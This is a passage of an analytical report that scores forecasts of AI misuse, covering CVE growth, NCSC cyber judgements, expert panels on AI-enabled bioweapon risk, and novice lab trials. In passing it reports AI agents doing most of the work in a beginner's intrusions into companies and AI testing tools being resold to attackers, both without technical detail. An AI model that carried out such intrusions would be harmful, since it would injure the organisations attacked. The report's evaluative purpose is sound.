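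These effects are large for political persuasion, and they are strong evidence that AI can change voters' minds. But people can move on a preference scale without changing their vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100 in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to talk to the chatbot and heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign most people ignore political messages and both parties can use the same tools. In the formula above, the experiments help estimate the share of people who change their minds once AI reaches them, but they provide almost no information about how many people it would reach.

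Kapoor and Narayanan think the main obstacle for disinformation is reaching people. AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and they expect the extra supply to go mostly to partisans who already agree with it. This fits what happened to Doppelganger. It is less clear that the argument will hold for AI agents, which can run accounts and talk to people without supervision. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that such agents could let influence campaigns manipulate beliefs across whole populations. The distribution argument would be weaker if agents could build an audience for each fake account. Counting the real people who follow and reply to these accounts would test the warning better than counting the accounts themselves, which would be a bad test for the same reason that daily activity was in 2024.

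Some of the harm might come from bad actors dismissing real evidence as a deepfake. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries about this more than about people being duped. A politician could do this even in an election with no deepfakes, so counts of AI content would not measure it. Checking a forecast of this harm would require counting the genuine recordings that politicians called fake and measuring how many voters believed the politicians.

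## Checking the forecasts of software flaws and AI-assisted attacks

Software flaws are easier to count than votes changed by disinformation, because the people who find them record them in a public catalogue. Each entry is a CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and the count changes daily. A flaw does no harm until an attacker uses it, so the number of CVEs is only a proxy for harm, but one organisation has forecast that number with a stated probability.

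### A forecast that anyone can score

In February 2026, FIRST (2026), an association of teams that respond to cyberattacks, predicted a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% prediction interval of 30,012 to 117,673.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) describes FIRST's forecasting method as a new statistical model based on past CVE records and publication trends. FIRST also used the model for 2025, when its yearly prediction was off by 7.48%. Data like these show how fast the catalogue has grown, but they don't measure how good AI has become at finding flaws.

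The interval looks lopsided, since the upper bound is about 58,000 above the median and the lower bound only 29,000 below it. In proportion, though, it is even. The upper bound is 1.98 times the median, and the median is 1.98 times the lower bound. This suggests that the model puts a bell curve on the logarithm of the count, which makes sense for a quantity that can double but can't fall below zero. If so, the chance that the total exceeds a number *x* depends on

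*z* = ln(*x* / 59,427) / 0.415

which is how many standard deviations *x* lies above the median on the logarithmic scale. (The 0.415 is the value that leaves a 5% chance of exceeding the upper bound.) For 100,000 CVEs, *z* is 1.25 and the chance is about 10%. For 50,000, *z* is −0.42 and the chance is about 66%. FIRST nevertheless announced that 2026 would be the first year with more than 50,000 CVEs, although its own interval implied a one-in-three chance that it wouldn't be. Computer Weekly (2026) also quotes FIRST as calling 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible", and the same curve gives that range a chance of about 24%.

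The median was almost exactly what a simple trend would have given. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a monthly count taken from the catalogue's own files, lists 24,647 CVEs in 2022 and 47,801 in 2025. That is growth of 24.7% a year, and continuing at that rate gives about 59,600 for 2026. Growth rates measured over any period from one to five years give between 57,500 and 62,100.

### From 59,427 to more than 100,000

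On 18 June, Salivio (2026) reported in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* that FIRST had revised its forecast. The new number was based on an analysis by Gamblin (2026), a co-author of the forecast, in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. He applied exponential smoothing, which extends a series while giving the most weight to recent data, to daily CVE counts from January 2020 to the end of April 2026, and got a forecast of 65,632 CVEs for the year.

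The table compares his monthly projections with Epoch AI's counts.

| Month in 2026 | Revised forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | −22% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | −30% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | −41% |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | −55% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | −62% |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | −66% |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | −68% |

The revision was out of date before FIRST published it, because its data stopped in April and the May count was already 28% above the projection. Gamblin had warned that the model assumed current conditions would persist, but he described the risk that the total would be lower than projected.

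He had a good reason for this. Most of the growth up to April came from two organisations adding more entries to the catalogue. The code-sharing site GitHub added 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly by giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. The security company VulnCheck went from 26 to 837. A backlog eventually runs out, so this kind of growth should slow.

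AI then became a much larger source of new flaws. Epoch AI links a large jump in reports to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave to selected partners so they could find flaws in their own software. By mid-November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thought AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing" (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck credited only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's own programme. If Bressers is right, most of the AI-found flaws came from other people and companies searching code with AI tools.

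In May, Gamblin estimated that AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of all CVEs, but he expected AI to matter much more in the second half of the year. His model could not account for that expectation because it learned only from past counts.

In September the CVE total passed both the original median and the revised forecast. Late that month, Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a projection of 96,000 for the year, alongside figures from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The count passed that projection about six weeks later. Assuming that every remaining day would bring as many CVEs as an average day in August would have produced a forecast of about 105,000.

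On 13 November VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, about 2.6% fewer. Cornelißen gives no reason for the gap. VulnCheck likely includes some entries that CVE.ICU and Epoch AI leave out, such as those the catalogue's managers withdrew as duplicates or mistakes. A delay at CVE.ICU probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI's count would also have been lower than VulnCheck's, at close to 96,000 on the 13th, if new entries were spread evenly through the month.

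FIRST's score doesn't depend on which count is used. Epoch AI had 109,348 CVEs by 5 December. If December as a whole matches November's pace of 574 a day, the total for the year will be

106,057 + 31 × 574 ≈ 124,000

The February median would then be 52% too low and the June revision 47% too low. The total will very probably end up above the 90% interval too. It would stay inside only if the catalogue gained no more than 320 CVEs a day for the rest of the year, a pace last seen in July. A slowdown over Christmas is unlikely to be enough, because December's total would have to be a third below November's. From 2020 to 2025, December's total was below November's only once, by 14%.

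On FIRST's probability curve, a total of 124,000 or more flaws had about a 4% chance. One miss doesn't prove that the interval was too narrow. The interval was also much more useful than the median, because a security team that had prepared for its upper bound would be about 5% short, while a team that had prepared for the median would face twice as many flaws as it expected.

### Why FIRST reported a 46% overshoot in June

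According to FIRST's June update, the number of CVEs up to April was 46.3% above the February forecast. That percentage can't be relative to the full-year median of 59,427, because a year 46% above the median would total about 87,000 CVEs, and FIRST raised its forecast only to about 66,000, 11% above the median.

Gamblin's monthly figures show that the 46.3% came from comparing each month with a February baseline that adds up to 43,757 CVEs for the year. He calls this baseline FIRST's forecast and doesn't mention the published February median of 59,427. The median implied that CVEs would rise by 24% from 2025, whereas the baseline implied that they would fall by 8%.

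The published forecast was doing well at that point. CVEs in the first four months were 27% above the same months of 2025, close to the growth needed to reach the forecast's median. Most of the reported overshoot arose because the baseline had assumed a decline.

The reason the two forecasts differed is less certain. FIRST gave separate errors for its yearly and quarterly predictions of 2025, so it probably uses separate models for long and short periods, and the monthly forecasts from one need not add up to the yearly forecast from the other. Monthly counts varied far too little in 2025 for the 26% gap to come from adding up monthly medians, which can give less than the yearly median when the distribution is skewed.

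Salivio gives the 46.3% and 59,427 figures in consecutive paragraphs, as if one measured the other. Anyone who read only that article would have concluded that FIRST's main forecast had failed by April, when it actually failed several months later.

### How many of the flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, which Cornelißen reports has stayed at about 1.4%. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November.

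Because the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed stable, the number of exploited flaws has grown about as fast as the total. If 1.4% of flaws are exploited, 50,000 flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400. Other records show slower growth in exploited flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a comparison that Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, made using CISA's list of known exploited flaws.

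| Record | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's catalogue, to mid-November 2026 | Roughly the same as CVEs | More than 100% |
| Google's count, January to August 2026 | 67% | 79% |
| CISA's list, as Talos reported in October 2026 | 37% | 105% |

Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited by the end of August, according to Greig, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The table scales both the 141 and Epoch AI's count of CVEs up to a full year.

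The three records differ partly because they have different rules for what to include. VulnCheck lists almost ten times as many flaws as Google counts. CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence that the flaw has been exploited, so its list lags behind the attacks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without affecting how many are exploited. A fall in the exploited share could therefore result solely from the catalogue becoming more complete.

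All of these counts will probably rise as attackers start using flaws that are already public. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. On 5 December, about two-fifths of the year's CVEs were less than 80 days old, so attackers have probably not yet used many of the ones they eventually will.

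The new flaws also look more severe than Gamblin expected in May. In Epoch AI's data, 46% of the CVEs published in November were of high or critical severity, up from 41% in 2025. Gamblin had described most of the coming CVEs from GitHub and VulnCheck as low in severity, and expected fewer than 1% of them to need urgent action.

Even so, twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as much harm. Talos's researchers point out that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and that they use the same ones against many organisations. Suppose attackers are using ten flaws in a company's software, and for each one there is a 10% chance that the company hasn't installed the fix. The chance that they have at least one way in is

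1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

With 20 such flaws, the company's risk is 88%, so doubling the number of exploited flaws raises it by only about a third. The increase is proportionally larger for a careful company, though its risk is still far lower. If it has a 1% chance of missing each fix, the same doubling raises its risk from about 10% to 18%.

Defenders' work also grows more slowly than the number of flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of FIRST's June update, notes that software makers were fixing more flaws in each update but not releasing updates more often. According to Hinton, Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already used. Many of Microsoft's customers would have installed that release much as they would one with 100 fixes.

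Defenders find many of the flaws. Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser and 271 that it fixed in version 150. These discoveries add to the surge in CVEs, but fixing each flaw may have prevented an attack. If criminals had found the same flaws first and kept quiet, there would have been fewer CVEs and probably more harm.

But a flaw that a defender finds can still help attackers once it is public. In early 2026 an autonomous AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. If so, AI helps defenders who update quickly but puts slower ones at greater risk.

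### Scoring the NCSC's probability words

The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, made forecasts about attacks themselves. Its January 2024 assessment covered two years, and its May 2025 assessment runs to 2027. Both attach a defined probability term to most judgements, such as "highly likely", which means roughly 80–90%. The table lists eight judgements that a reader can at least try to check.

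| Made in | Judgement | Stated chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Probably true, but the size is unknown |
| 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Apparently didn't happen |
| 2024 | AI speeds up attacks on newly fixed flaws | Highly likely | Unclear for those two years |
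| 2025 | The most significant development is AI that helps find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | Looks right |
| 2025 | AI hacking tools spread to a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | True |
| 2025 | AI improves existing methods and doesn't create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | True so far |
| 2025 | The time from disclosure to exploitation shrinks further | Almost certain | True so far |
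| 2025 | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Open |

The NCSC's most impressive judgement was the one about finding flaws. It came almost a year before the surge in CVEs and was more specific than a prediction that AI would make attacks worse. It is only a partial success, because the NCSC was writing about attackers, and the best evidence so far is of defenders and researchers finding flaws. In January 2024 the NCSC had expected that finding flaws would still rely on human expertise in the near term. That seems to have held for the two years the assessment covered but not for much longer, since Hacktron's agent found the BeyondTrust flaw at about the end of that period.

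The median time to exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days, which supports another of the 2025 judgements. Some of that fall might be an artefact. If VulnCheck's figure for 2026 covers flaws published that year, it leaves out those that attackers will first use later, which lowers the median. VulnCheck's figures also can't show whether AI caused the fall.

A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Five of the judgements in the table look true: the first from 2024 and the first four from 2025. Taking the middle of each range, two of them had a stated chance of 97.5% and three of 85%, so the average score is

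(2 × 0.025² + 3 × 0.15²) / 5 = 0.014

This is a weak test, despite the excellent score, because all five events happened. A forecaster who put 100% on everything would have received a perfect score of zero. The outcomes are also related, since all five become more likely if AI gets better at hacking. A better test would include some events that didn't happen.

The forecast about fully automated attacks could eventually be scored, at about 0.09 if no such attack occurs and 0.49 if one does. This will be difficult because the NCSC did not say how advanced an attack must be to count. If an AI agent broke into a company through a forgotten password, with no human help, the attack would be automated but hardly advanced.

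### The rise in attacks since September

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were running software meant to test a client's defences, with either cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than people do, and cost little to run. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

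This fits the NCSC's forecast that AI tools would spread to more attackers. The agency had expected skilled criminals to adapt commercial tools for testing defences. As it had predicted, it also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

However, the NCSC both made the forecast and supplied the evidence, and it gave no count of the attacks. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws. Both reports could be correct. If attackers who used to work by hand switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks rise sharply even when the total stays the same. For example, if a gang that carried out 100 attacks a month by hand now carries out 110 with AI, its AI-assisted attacks have risen from zero to 110, but its total has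 risen by only ten. Alternatively, the evidence of a larger total may have arrived during those three weeks.

The current tools are also "noisy", meaning defenders can easily detect them, so an AI-assisted attack is more likely to enter the NCSC's records than a careful attack by a person. If later tools are harder to detect, the number of recorded attacks could fall even as the total rises.

A regular count of incidents would help check the forecasts. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026. This number alone can't show whether attacks are increasing, but it predates the autumn rise, so it would be a good baseline if the agency publishes the same figure for the same months of 2027.

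The NCSC has meanwhile made new forecasts, including in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. In its annual report, the agency makes the unusually specific judgement that it is "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. A single confirmed case would show that the forecast was right, provided that investigators can tell whether the malware was AI-powered. When he launched the report, the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned more vaguely of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, a phrase that isn't on the government's probability scale.

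The largest gap in the evidence is data on financial losses. The NCSC did not estimate what the autumn's attacks cost, and neither CVEs nor lists of exploited flaws record losses. Attack counts are a poor guide to losses, because a thousand automated break-ins would look like a dramatic rise even if they stole nothing, while a single attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 can cost billions. The FBI's total of reported losses for 2026, due next spring, will cover the first months of the rise, but it depends on victims filing complaints and will mostly reflect investment scams and other fraud. It also can't include losses that defenders prevented by fixing flaws before anyone exploited them.

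## Checking expert forecasts of AI capability and of its help to novices

FIRST and the NCSC each made their forecasts in-house. Researchers also ask panels of dozens of people for a probability or a date and report the median answer. They have asked panels when AI will be able to do something dangerous, and how much that ability will help an untrained person who tries it. In the cases checked so far, panels mostly expected the ability to arrive later than it did and to help untrained people more than it did.

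The best evidence on both comes from biology, where the feared misuse is a novice making a dangerous virus.

### When AI would match expert virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked participants how likely a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI had reached each of 13 levels of ability.

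The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the 13 levels too.

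So the panel's typical forecast for the virology test was at least five years late. But a check made this early can only catch forecasts that were too late. Most participants expected the various abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and it is too early to know whether an ability expected in 2032 will take until 2045.

The risk estimates are much harder to check than the dates. At 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 98.5% under the higher estimate and 99.7% under the lower, so a year without one would barely favour the lower estimate.

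A later survey provides an indirect check on the first panel's conditional estimate. After o3 had passed the test, the institute asked 77 forecasters about 2028 again, and their median was 0.3%. If the conditional estimate had been a good guide to forecasters' later views, the median should have been nearer 1.5%, especially since the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The second panel had a different mix of people, which may explain some of the gap. But perhaps the first panel had imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be more useful in practice than o3.

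Another answer from the first study supports this. The median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That capability is far more alarming than a good test score, yet the median estimate for it was slightly lower. The experts thought this risk would fall to 0.4% if AI models were protected against being tricked into giving dangerous help and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

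### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI progress

Forecasters often underestimated AI outside biology too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

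| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
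| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

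The sample is small and Todd chose it himself. The survey behind the 2054 date covered more than 1,000 AI researchers, but several of the other forecasts come from a single panel that he joined in August 2025. Three of his five formal forecasts on that panel fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. The rows of the table are also related, because the same improvement in reasoning would raise scores in both mathematics and programming. Todd scored some forecasts before they were due, which makes those that were too low easier to find than those that were too high. For example, his forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high.

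Todd's scoring covers capability and revenue much more than harm. The forecasts in it that come closest to AI's effects on society are about GDP and employment. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on either by now, and he judges that they were right. His results on test scores are therefore not a reason to raise every forecast about AI, including forecasts of fraud and cybercrime.

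### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well.

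The participants worked alone, without instructors, and had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. A standard calculation puts the effect of AI between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better.

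The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group took about six days less on average. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,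 so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the actual results. The table also includes the success rates that Active Site assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

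| Who | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The forecast for novices without AI wasn't clearly wrong. If their true success rate had been the forecast 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would have succeeded about 9% of the time. The forecast for novices with AI was much worse. If their true rate had been the forecast 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million.

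Whether the forecasters also overestimated uplift depends partly on how it is measured. The trial rules out a gain of 15 percentage points fairly firmly, but its confidence interval includes a ratio of 2.3. The forecasters may have been roughly right that AI doubles a novice's chances, and wrong mainly about how low those chances are. However, the pooled estimate of 1.42 makes a smaller effect more likely.

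Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, the closest in the table to the trial's pooled estimate. The virologists seem to have greatly overrated novices in general, while expecting AI to make a smaller proportional difference. There were only 17 virologists, so none of this is certain.

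Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would be a poor test of the 7% forecast, because with a true rate of 7%, anywhere from one to ten of 77 people (1% to 13%) could easily succeed.

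### Why a high test score didn't produce successful novices

Novices had access to the same o3 model that beat most virologists on a test, but they mostly failed in the laboratory. One possible reason is that experts write the questions in such tests, with the right technical terms and relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Many in the AI group also didn't use all of the models' abilities, and 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show manual techniques. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

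AI helps novices much more with tasks on a computer than with hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

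The success rate can be low even when the ratio is large. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives novices' accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even with AI they got most answers wrong. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were limiting the models' performance.

Hands-on skill may also explain less of the laboratory result than it first seemed to. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines Active Site participants' conversations with the models. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen correctly. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 completed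 the task. Those 12 are 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so bad advice from the models may have stopped some people who could have done the practical work.

The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, since people who got the planning right may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about AI in mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about AI now.

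### Trials since then

There seem to be no published results from a later laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. Such trials fall behind, according to METR, because the Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with and without AI, but only ten people took part.

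Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from November 2026 with newer models. Novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial can't really show this because it had no group without AI, though low scores in both groups would be some evidence that novices can't yet write a working plan even with AI. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

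There is even less evidence on hacking, although hacking is closer to the forecasts of cybercrime. No public randomised trial seems to have compared novice hackers with and without AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed students who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest, which shows how they used it but not how well they would have done without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) studied a single beginner.

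Real cases suggest that AI can help unskilled hackers a great deal. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who broke into 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The same person probably would not have managed this alone. But we can't estimate a success rate from this case, because failed attempts by other beginners would not make the news and nobody knows how many there were.

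Test scores may also be a better guide to uplift in hacking than in biology. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a company's network. If a model can carry out a whole attack, a novice only has to get access to it and give it a target, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to do the practical work. The Active Site result therefore doesn't show that AI gives novice hackers little help.

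### Panel forecasts of cybercrime that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute does not seem to have published a score for any resolved question about AI-enabled fraud or cyberattacks. Panels and prediction markets have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The analysis found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so the general record may not carry over to AI misuse.

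The panel's most useful open forecasts are of the FBI's yearly total of reported losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers from May and June 2026 under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress until 2030.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
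| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If losses grow steadily between 2026 and 2028, these forecasts imply losses in 2027 of about $30 billion with slow progress and $39 billion with rapid progress. These figures almost exactly match Deloitte's predictions for 2027 in its base and aggressive scenarios. The experts may have known Deloitte's numbers, so the agreement isn't independent support for those numbers.

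Even with rapid progress, the experts expect losses to grow by only about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, compared with 38% a year from 2020 to 2025. The gap between the two columns is their estimate of what faster AI progress would add, not of AI's total effect, because criminals have AI in both scenarios.

The panel also gave forecasts for a much worse event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance of this by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. These forecasts will be hard to use as a test of how well people predict misuse, since an accident, such as an AI error in a power grid, would also count.

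The panel also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The precise resolution criterion let the institute rule at once that this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

The loss forecasts can be tested against a clear record, but they are conditional on the pace of AI progress, so nobody will know which forecast to score until 2030. If the FBI reports losses of $28 billion for 2026, the forecast for slow progress will be 11% too low and the one for rapid progress 11% too high.

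## Where the errors came from

The table lists the main forecasts checked so far, ordered by due date. Where no record measures exactly what the forecaster meant, the "observed" column gives the figure from the closest match.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Due | Predicted | Observed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crootof | Deepfakes that disrupt an election and pass 2 million views | 2018 | At least one | None known | Too high |
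| Forrester | Cost of deepfake scams | 2020 | Over $250 million | No record | Probably far too high |
| Cybersecurity Ventures | Cost of ransomware | 2021 | $20 billion | $1 billion in ransoms, other costs unknown | Unclear |
| Johnson and colleagues | Malicious AI activity online | Mid-2024 | Daily | Daily | Right, but easily met |
| Cybersecurity Ventures | Cost of all cybercrime | 2025 | $10.5 trillion | About $0.5 trillion in measurable costs | Probably far too high |
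| UK government | Deepfakes shared | 2025 | 8 million | No count | Can't be checked |
| Panel of 77 forecasters | Novices with AI who finish laboratory tasks | 2025 | 27% | 5% | Too high |
| Panel of 68 forecasters | When AI matches virologists on a test | No date set | After 2030 | April 2025 | At least five years late |
| Experts cited by Europol | Synthetic share of online content | 2026 | Up to 90% | About half of new English articles | Too high for articles |
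| FIRST | New CVEs | 2026 | 59,427 | 109,348 by 5 December | Too low |
| Todd | AI's score on FrontierMath | 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too low |
| Gartner | Share of attacks involving generative AI | 2027 | 17% | 2% to 25%, depending on the record | Can't be checked |
| Deloitte | US fraud losses | 2027 | $40 billion | $20.9 billion in 2025 | Open, path 6% too high so far |
| Deloitte | Losses from AI email fraud | 2027 | $11.5 billion | $3.0 billion in 2025, with or without AI | Open, path 91% too high so far |
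| NCSC | AI for finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant development | 2027 | 80–90% chance | Surge in AI-found flaws | Looks right |

The forecasts that were too low were mostly about what AI can do, such as passing a test or finding software flaws, while those that were too high were mostly about what people do with it.

### What pushes forecasts up

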